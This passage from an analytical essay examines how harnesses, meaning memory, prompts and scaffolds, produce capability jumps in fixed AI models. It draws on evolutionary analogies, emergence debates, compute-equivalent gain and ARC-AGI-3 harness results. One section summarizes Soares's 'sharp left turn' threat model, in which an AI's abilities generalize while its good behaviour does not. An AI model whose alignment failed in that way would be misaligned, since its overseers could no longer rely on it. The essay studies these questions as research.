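Robotics had no comparable achievement in everyday movement when AI reached this point. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) describes a December 2025 conference where speakers warned that, although humanoid robots could do backflips and kickbox, many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

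Brooks was therefore wrong, at least for machines, about which abilities to build first. Claude helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without first learning to move around in the physical world. It may have acquired some of the lower layer secondhand, because it learned from text written by people with bodies. But if a machine can get what it needs from text, engineers don't have to build from the bottom.

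The same events seem to support the claim that reasoning is the easier part, and Erdil had predicted in 2024 that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing or surgery. But reasoning still took a lot of computation. Erdil estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in its first 30 years, and says that leading AI systems were already using more computation than that, along with far more data. The evidence also fits an explanation that doesn't involve evolution. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that AI does well where the rules are fixed and something can check its answers quickly, as in chess. Lean provides that kind of check for mathematics. The robots fit this explanation better than the evolutionary one, because a robot can practice a difficult movement like a backflip under fixed conditions, while stairs and glasses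 vary from house to house.

According to the same essay, AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". The Riemann proof has made that judgment out of date for mathematical research, but it is weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked as quickly.

So the first premise is partly true. Some upper layers came quickly, but the bodies of early animals did not change explosively. The second premise is weak if "cheap" means that little work was needed. The evidence still supports a narrower idea, that lower layers can make possible a faster way of accumulating improvements. The best example is human culture, which is also the case people most often apply to AI.

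### The human leap

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Humans have since built cities and gone to the Moon, and most of this progress came in the last 10,000 years, when their brains barely changed. If a small difference between brains can have such large effects, AI systems might also pass a point after which their abilities grow very quickly.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls this point the "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need practice at its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. As evidence that the change would be sudden, he notes that humans put a sharp bend in several measures of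 what animals can do, including airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He mainly fears that the system's good behavior would fail to generalize along with its abilities.

Soares's turn may not be a capability burst. He says it does not depend on an AI improving itself, but he leaves open whether new weights would cause it. If the turn happened during training, it would be a jump in the base model instead. The human case supports the burst claim only if the leap came from something people built on top of their brains.

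Soares lists the replies he usually hears, including that natural selection did not optimize very intelligently and that humans owe their lead to culture. He does not try to answer them there, but other writers have developed both of these arguments.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, developed one of them. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the leading defender of gradual progress since his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, not for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, and that an individual gains little by passing on knowledge. When conditions changed and these skills began to matter for survival, they improved quickly. A process can therefore make steady progress on what it selects for and still make abrupt progress on what it ignores. People who build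 AI select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow steadily.

For harnesses, this argument implies that jumps should be rare in the performance of companies' main products, which they constantly work to improve, and more common on measures that nobody has been tuning for. The ARC-AGI-3 result is consistent with this, though it is only one case. The test's standard harness was meant to give all models equal conditions and was not tuned to get the best out of any of them. The same reasoning would also apply to many dangerous abilities, which ordinary developers have no reason to optimize.

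### How well Christiano's reply holds up

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture if evolution had selected for it. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AI systems. Christiano's reply depends on both answers being yes. Ngo gives a 50% chance of a yes to the first and 30% to the second, though he says neither question is easy to make precise.

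On the first question, Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and gives each a probability. Culture may be of little use to a species without near-human general and social skills (40%). It may be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly, because communication takes at least two animals and a listener may not share anything in return (45%). Or it may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Only the second reason fits Christiano's argument well. The other two imply that culture can develop quickly once other skills are in place.

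The option that culture is of little use at first comes with some arithmetic, for which Ngo draws on work by Lewis and Laland. Suppose that each learner has a chance p of copying a skill correctly. The chain of learners then lasts for an average of

1/(1 − p)

attempts, counting the one that fails. At p = 0.90 this is 10, and at p = 0.95 it is 20. At 0.99 it is 100. A small improvement in copying therefore greatly lengthens the time for which a group keeps a skill and can build on it.

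The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get every step of a job right. A memory or a planning tool might add almost nothing to a model that fails at one step in ten, but a great deal to one that fails at one in a hundred. If so, base-level competence would affect both when upper layers start to help and how much they can eventually add. However, the formula assumes that all steps are equally hard and that nobody corrects mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard skills would smooth the curve, because the easy ones would start to spread earlier.

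On the second question, Ngo doubts that AI researchers are much better than evolution at noticing what matters. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also do not design the details of a network. Those details come from an automatic training process that they only partly understand, and developers may fail to specify the abilities they want. Ngo expects Christiano to answer that sudden jumps are rare in the history of other technologies. But AI is unusual because the computing power behind it grows exponentially. If a good idea is worth more when more computing power is available, an idea found late will produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

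The same reasoning applies to harnesses if we replace computing with the competence of the base model. Suppose that models improve for two years before anyone thinks of preserving their reasoning between moves. When someone does, two years of unused benefit arrive at once. If an engineer had done it at the start, the initial gain would have been smaller and would have grown a little with each new model.

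Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and says writing the post moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast change.

### What culture preserved

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that is missing from AI development. Most of what an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit only its genes, and natural selection changes the mix of genes very slightly from one generation to the next. Culture allowed humans to pass on part of what they had learned as well.

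Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. By this estimate, even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates improvements about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does. The leap was sharp because almost everything that brains learned had been lost with each generation, so any species that found a way to keep it could gain a great deal.

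Pope thinks AI developers have no such reserve. They put most of their computing into training one large model, where every update stays in the weights, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and deleting each one after taking a single small lesson from it. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if systems did AI research or improved their own training data, but he does not consider human evolution a guide to either.

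Pope's description of animals is too stark, since many young animals learn from their parents. More accurately, human knowledge builds up from one generation to the next, while what other animals pass on mostly stays the same.

Pope intended this as an objection to the evolutionary argument, but it also strengthens one part of it. If he is right about humans, the leap came from a new layer that made better use of existing brains, not from a better brain. According to the burst claim, harnesses can do the same for models.

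### Whether a memory restores the likeness

Pope was comparing evolution with training, but his short-lived animals more closely resemble a trained model used without a memory. During a session, the model may work out how a large program is organized or why one of its tests keeps failing. When the session ends, the harness discards the context, and the next session starts from the same weights without these findings. A harness with a memory keeps them for later sessions. Pope attributes the human leap to this change, and a harness can make it without changing the model's weights.

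The notes can even be passed on faster and more accurately than human culture. A person takes years to learn what a teacher knows and gets some of it wrong, but a harness can give thousands of agents an exact copy of a file at once.

The reserve is probably much smaller, though. Early humans with language started with almost no accumulated knowledge. A language model has trained on much of what people have written, so AI has already had much of the benefit of culture. A memory can add only what the model has not already learned, such as the quirks of one company's software or the results of yesterday's experiments. This could still help a lot on long projects, but Pope's factor of 100,000 does not apply to AI.

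Culture also does more than save notes. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes argues that progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without a fixed limit. He thinks Pope's argument covers only how ideas are produced and transmitted. A healthy science also removes mistakes from its textbooks, so the next generation of students learns from better ones. When Byrnes wrote, he saw nothing similar in publicly available AI models, which could accumulate results only within a context window or through further training.

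A memory lets a model accumulate results beyond one context window, but someone or something still has to choose which ones to keep. The harness can do this when a proof checker or a program's tests can judge the results. Otherwise the model must decide which of its conclusions to keep, and a model with poor judgment will fill its memory with mistakes and then rely on them. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians built most of their subject without proof checkers, by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible, and that this sense improves with experience. A model with fixed weights can reread its notes, but its underlying judgment does not change.

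The phrase "brains barely changed" obscures a difference between the two cases. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or more than 30,000 for every letter. Erdil concludes that genes can encode only the general design of the brain and how it learns, and that experience has to set the strengths of the connections. Those strengths are the counterpart of a model's weights. Culture therefore changed people's weights by training each new generation on better material, which in AI would count as producing a new base model.

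A closer human parallel to a harness is a pencil. Most adults can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can on paper, which gives them this ability at once, without retraining. The method takes 100 single-digit multiplications, plus some adding. Someone who gets each multiplication right 99% of the time will get all 100 right on only about 37% of attempts, while someone who is right 99.9% of the time will do so on about 90%. The tool produces a sudden gain, but how useful it is depends on the person's reliability at each step. Checking and correcting the work would raise both figures.

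The history of culture gives little support to the other half of the argument's conclusion, that the base limits the gains. People with much the same genes went from stone tools to spacecraft, and nobody has identified a genetic limit to that progress. If chimpanzees could not support such a culture at all, biology suggests a minimum that a base has to reach, more than a limit on what it can support afterward. But culture also retrains brains, so its history cannot rule out a limit for models whose weights stay fixed.

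### What the analogy can offer

The comparison is most useful as a source of mechanisms that people can look for in AI systems while holding the weights constant:

- If memory works as culture did, its benefit should grow as sessions accumulate, and should shrink where nothing can separate good notes from bad ones.
- If reliability works as copying accuracy does, the same harness should help a slightly more reliable model much more than a less reliable one, at least on long tasks.
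- If Christiano is right about selection, jumps should be most common on measures that developers have neglected.
- If prompts work like the weak linkage that Gerhart and Kirschner describe, a short instruction should sometimes release a complex ability that the model already had, and should fail where it had none.

We can't predict from biology how large the jumps will be or how often they will come, and the gains in the examples vary widely. Simon's watchmaker gains a factor of about 2,000 from building in layers when interruptions are common and about 1.5 when they are rare. Early animals changed at about ten times the background rate, and Pope's estimate for culture is a factor of 100,000. Each figure depends on how much the older process wasted, which for AI depends on the model, the task and the previous harness.

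## What counts as a jump on a fixed model

Anyone who reports a jump has to state the model, the tasks, the old and new harnesses, and the resource limit for each run. Some notation makes that easier.

Performance on a set of tasks is a function of the model, the harness and the inference budget:

C(M, H, B).

C is the average score of model M in harness H with budget B. It has to be an average because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A capability burst is a large, quick rise in C while M stays the same.

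An evaluator measures C with one harness, H₀, and one budget, B₀. The elicitation gap is the distance between that result and the best possible one:

gap = max C(M, H, B) − C(M, H₀, B₀),

where the maximum covers all allowed harnesses and budgets. There has to be a rule about what to allow, because a harness with the answers written into it would give any model a perfect score. The line is hard to draw in practice. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The techniques most strongly associated with high scores were those that built the structure of the task into the harness, so part of the competence came from the harness's author. The maximum is also unknown. A better harness proves that the gap was at least a certain size, but unless the score is perfect, no experiment proves that it was no larger.

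A sharp rise in C can have four causes. The scoring method may make gradual gains look sudden, the new agent may use more compute per task, the old setup may have handicapped the model, or the whole system may have an ability that the model lacks on its own. These causes can occur together. One way to separate them is to check for each in that order and see how much of the gain remains each time.

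### Scores that hide gradual gains

Many tests turn a matter of degree into a pass or a fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this with a hidden quality score Z and a threshold τ, where the test measures only how often Z exceeds τ. If Z rises steadily, the pass rate can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply as typical outputs cross the threshold. An evaluator can check for this by rescoring the same outputs with partial credit, for instance by counting how many steps of each solution are right. If partial credit rose only a little, the pass mark produced the jump.

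In 2022 and 2023, researchers debated this effect in larger models rather than in better harnesses. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. They collected dozens of such cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

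Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test accepts only a perfect answer of L tokens. If errors are independent, the score is about p^L. With five tokens, a rise in p from 0.4 to 0.8 takes the score from 1% to 33%. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that gave no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. It also looked smooth under the original scoring once they used enough questions to detect the small models' rare successes.

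Later work does not fully support either side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only when a model's pretraining loss, a continuous measure of its prediction errors, falls below a threshold. The threshold remained when the abilities were scored continuously. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds. When asked to add numbers longer than any in training, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general skill and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a series with one model at each size could still show a sudden jump when it passed from one group to the other. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the pass mark had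 not created them.

An evaluator comparing harnesses needs repeated runs as well as partial credit, because a difference between two single runs can be luck. A jump that comes from pass-or-fail scoring can still matter to anyone who needs the whole job done. A program that is 95% right may not run, and a break-in that gets past only nine of ten defenses fails.

### More computing per task

Some harnesses do better mostly because they use more compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a method in which a second model rates 100 candidate answers to a math problem and submits the one it rates highest. This costs about 200 times as much as generating a single answer.

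Extra attempts can turn a rare success into a common one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 2%, a hundred attempts give 87%. But an agent gets this benefit only if something can pick out the successful attempt.

To check whether extra computing caused the gain, an evaluator gives the old harness the same computing budget as the new one, either as longer reasoning or as more attempts with the same method of choosing among them. Ideally, the evaluator compares the two harnesses over a range of budgets. If the old harness matches the new one when given the same budget, extra computing explains the gain. If the new harness does better at every budget, something else must be helping. Each harness may also do better at some budgets, in which case the better choice depends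 on how much computing the user has available.

### Faults in the old setup

An agent can do the work and still fail a test because of how it submits the result. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in open-source software. The agents often saved their changes to the project's history too early, so the evaluator received an empty file. A rule requiring them to check the file before submitting raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

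In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and found a more serious fault. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, but the model did not write the wrong answers.

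Evaluators can look for such faults by reading failed runs for correct work that the old setup lost or kept the model from finishing. They then repair only that fault and rerun the test. If a small repair recovers most of the new harness's gain, the old score was too low and the new harness added little. Such a fault partly explains the low score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

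### New abilities of the whole system

Some gains remain after all these checks. The simplest come from tools that provide something the model otherwise lacks, such as the contents of a file. A less obvious gain comes from a harness that calls the model many times. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that this alone can add an ability under certain conditions.

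One example is checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The model only has to determine whether a direct link runs from one given point to another, which amounts to looking up one entry in a table. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about links from each of them until it reaches the destination or has no points left to check. For N points, this takes at most N² queries.

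A model that has to answer the whole question alone can do only a limited number of operations one after another, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Writing out a little reasoning does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then few enough possible texts for a shallow circuit to check them all at once. Gai and colleagues conclude that no such model can solve every case of the route problem. Their proof relies on the conjecture NL ⊄ TC⁰, roughly that shallow circuits cannot solve every problem of this kind. Computer scientists widely believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

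The proof does not cover models that reason at length. In an experiment on arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to evaluate, small models trained to write out only a few steps did far worse alone than in a harness that checked each step. Models trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did as well without the harness.

Gai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. It solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt. A harness that called the model 85 times, combining groups of solutions into new ones, raised this to 43.6%. The researchers then trained copies of the model on transcripts from the harness to see whether they could learn to do the same work alone. The copies leveled off near 36%, while a larger model trained in the same way closed the gap with the harness.

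These are good reasons to credit the gain to the whole system, but only when it is compared with a model working in a single pass. To call an ability new in a stronger sense, an evaluator would have to allow the model alone as much reasoning, in a setup without faults, and still see it fail.

### A task with a hundred steps

The same harness can produce a jump with one model and almost nothing with another. Consider a task of n = 100 steps that all have to be right, like the long multiplication on paper, but with a harness that corrects mistakes. The model gets each step right with probability p, and the harness catches a share c of the errors. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

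C = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

If an agent without a harness gets each step right with probability p = 0.90, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.90¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A harness that catches 90% of errors lowers the chance of a bad step from 0.10 to 0.01. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and seems to have suddenly gained a new ability. At p = 0.99, the same harness raises success from 37% to 90%.

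This assumes that the harness catches the same share of errors for both models. If the model checks its own work, a weaker model will probably miss a larger share. If the model with p = 0.90 catches only half its errors, the chance of a bad step is 0.05 and the agent succeeds 0.6% of the time. It would more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, and the evaluator might conclude that the harness was useless.

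| Chance of getting a step right (p) | No harness | Harness catches half the errors | Harness catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The pattern depends on the average number of errors left in a run, n(1 − p)(1 − c). Nearly every run fails if this number is much more than one, and nearly every run succeeds if it is much less than one. Catching 90% of errors divides it by ten. At p = 0.90 it falls from ten to one, so some runs succeed. At p = 0.70 it falls from 30 to three, so success is still rare, and at p = 0.999 most runs already succeeded without the harness. If we count correct steps instead of finished tasks, the harness takes the model with p = 0.90 from 90% to 99%, so much of the apparent suddenness comes from the all-or-nothing score.

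Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same assumption about tokens and conceded in a footnote that it is false. The assumption can fail in several ways, which change the result in different directions.

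In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 50% would become 25%. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same apparent decline even if each task has a constant failure rate.

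Repeated runs provide evidence of such a mixture. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

A mixture of easier and harder tasks makes the jump in the example much smaller. Suppose the model gets steps right with probability 0.99 on half the tasks and 0.81 on the other half, which still averages 0.90. Without a harness, it now completes 18% of tasks instead of 0.003%, because it often succeeds on the easier half. A harness that catches 90% of errors raises this to 53%. The gain is still large, but it wouldn't look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

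Repeated attempts also help less when the tasks are a mixture of ones the model can solve and ones it can't. If the model has a one-in-five chance on every task, twenty attempts at a task will almost always include a success. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, twenty attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt does.

The length of a task can change how hard its steps are. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for a number of steps and then for twice as many. Accuracy on the same first steps was always lower in the longer version, mostly because the prompt contained longer lists. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context window, though reasoning before answering reduces this effect. A harness that removes errors early could therefore help more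 than the formula predicts.

A check can fail for the same reason as the work it checks. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. We can't tell from these figures how often agents catch mistakes, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered. But the figures show that a harness can give a model the right evidence without any benefit.

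The exact percentages in the example are therefore not predictions. More generally, the benefit of a harness depends on how many errors the model makes and how many of them the model or the harness can catch.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing harnesses, since the same harness in the table adds about five points to one model and more than 50 to another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a different unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made after training. The calculation has four steps:

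1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute T, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute T′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well.
4. Divide T′ by T.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that developers had trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It did better than GPT-3 on questions about facts, math and dates. Training Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 instead of only matching it, Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 20 on those questions.

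Most of the surveyed improvements had a gain above five. But Toolformer and many of the others involved extra training, which changes the weights, so those gains did not come from an upper layer alone. Among the methods that needed no extra training, showing the model a few solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and chain-of-thought prompting gave a gain of more than nine on many tests. An agent that searched over possible programs gave a gain of more than ten on a programming test, at about 80 times the cost per task.

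The main advantage of this unit is that a pass mark does not distort it. The calculation matches two models with equal performance, and they remain equal under any new scoring that keeps results in the same order. However, the unit does not separate the other causes of a jump. The programming agent's gain includes the effect of spending 80 times as much, and repairing a faulty test could also produce a large figure.

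Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also did not settle how the gains change with training compute or how well the gains combine. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) applies the measure to changes in how developers design and train models, and separates changes that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to show their full benefit.

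In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested such changes on small models and found that the gain from one change can vary a great deal. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Multiplying the separate gains from several changes predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The same series of models could also show exponential progress relative to one older design and none relative to another.

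These experiments concern training, but the same problems arise with harnesses. A harness's compute-equivalent gain depends on the model, and multiplying the gains from two harness improvements may overstate their combined effect.

### What "the model can do it" means

Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source coding agents on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite. All five used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but had different prompts, tools and workflows. The best agent solved 147 problems, at least one agent solved 184, and all five solved only 52. Hao and colleagues call the 37 problems that the best agent missed but another solved "scaffold-fixable headroom", meaning that the model could solve them with a suitable harness.

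The overlap could also come from luck. Suppose the five harnesses were identical, and GPT-4o always solved 48 of the problems, never solved 111, and had an even chance on each of the other 141. We would expect each run to solve about 118 problems, with about 52 solved by all five runs and about 184 solved by at least one. These overlap figures match the real ones, even though the harnesses make no difference in this example.

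The best agent's total of 147 is still far too high to be explained by luck. The other four solved between 102 and 119 problems, and chance would typically move a total by only about six in this example. The best harness therefore got more out of GPT-4o. Finding out how many of the 37 missed problems depend on the harness would require running each agent several times. No single agent scored 184. To reach that total by combining the five, an agent would have to choose the right solution to each problem without knowing which one would pass.

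So "GPT-4o can solve this problem" might mean that it does so in all five harnesses (52 problems), in the best one (147) or at least once in some harness (184). To make such a claim precise, we have to say which harnesses and budgets we allow and what success rate r we require. A model M can then do a task if C(M, H, B) ≥ r on that task for some allowed harness H and budget B. A company that wants an agent to work unattended needs r close to 1, but a small r may be enough for someone who can retry many times and tell when an attempt has worked.

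A single success is good evidence that a model can do a task at some low rate, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. No agent solved the other 116 problems, but a sixth harness might solve some of them. That possibility is one reason to keep a safety margin when the ability being tested is dangerous.

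## How large the jumps have been

Researchers have run many experiments that change the harness but keep the same model. Some found gains of more than 80 percentage points, and others found no statistically significant difference. The largest gains were on ARC-AGI-3, where the harness determines how much of a game the model can remember. The smallest were on programming tasks, where a harness of about 100 lines of code has matched commercial products.

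### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-designed, turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, then apply what they have learned to later levels of the same game. At least two people without special training solved every game, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but ARC Prize ranks leading models on 55 "semi-private" games that it has not published. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

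The score depends on how many levels a player clears and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. A model that needs more actions than the baseline gets less credit for the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

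Later levels also count for more. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, reports a run that cleared five of a game's six levels and scored 71.43%. That equals 15/21, the score for clearing the first five levels efficiently if the six levels are weighted 1 to 6. Under those weights, a model that gets stuck after two levels can score at most about 14%, so a harness that helps it clear later levels can raise its score a lot.

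### Keeping what the model has worked out

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of their play and attributed the failures to the models' reasoning. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified that objects moved as mirror images of each other, but then switched to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. However, the standard harness discarded the models' reasoning after every move, which might produce the same behavior.

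In a July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarized old context instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in its standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which includes both settings. ARC Prize used six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

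| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is between the best run in each harness, and those runs used different reasoning settings. At equal settings, the gain was between 36 and 81 points. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

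Extra compute can't explain these gains. ARC Prize reports that on the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and ran about 3.7 times as fast. Of the four possible causes of a jump, a handicap in the old setup fits this evidence best.

In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. But the difference could also be luck, because each result comes from a single run, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*.

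### Which change mattered more

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. Another difference between the harnesses complicated this, because the standard harness tells the model it can write down anything to carry forward and the Provider Adapter does not.

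| Old context | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, although the model never got its private reasoning back. It apparently needed some record of its conclusions, but not the original reasoning. When the model was not invited to take notes, however, keeping the reasoning made a large difference.

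These shares are very uncertain. Lencevicius counted one run per game in each configuration, and two runs of the same game in the standard harness scored 58 and 18. In another configuration, counting a different run of one game would raise the mean from 36.3 to 49.7. He also picked games where the Provider Adapter was already known to help, so the average gap across all games may be smaller.

### Comparing scores from different months

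Models can be compared fairly only if they were tested with the same standard harness, which changed around the start of June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that GPT and Gemini models had often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". Because the harness also dropped their private reasoning, they carried forward almost none of their thinking. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite notes, but it didn't rerun the six models it had already tested, which would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% is therefore not comparable with later scores.

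ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, both after that change. The harness OpenAI described in July kept and deleted the same material as the September 21 version that Lencevicius used. Its main features therefore seem to have stayed the same between the two tests, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% comes mostly from the difference between the models.

Astra may have had a larger budget than Sol, however. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run, but Astra's runs in the standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791. If the limit cut Sol's run short, some of Astra's lead came from its larger budget.

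ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. It also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which is close to Astra's best result in the Provider Adapter and far above its 62.7% in the standard harness. The November scores therefore probably don't come from the standard harness either.

### The dispute over which score is the model's

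OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. The two scores came from different harnesses. TNW argues that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system rather than the model OpenAI sells.

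ARC Prize defends the standard harness as an equal test for every model, and believes an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games using it. OpenAI replies that the harness does not reflect how people use its models, because ChatGPT and Codex keep earlier reasoning and summarize long conversations.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, and finds this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

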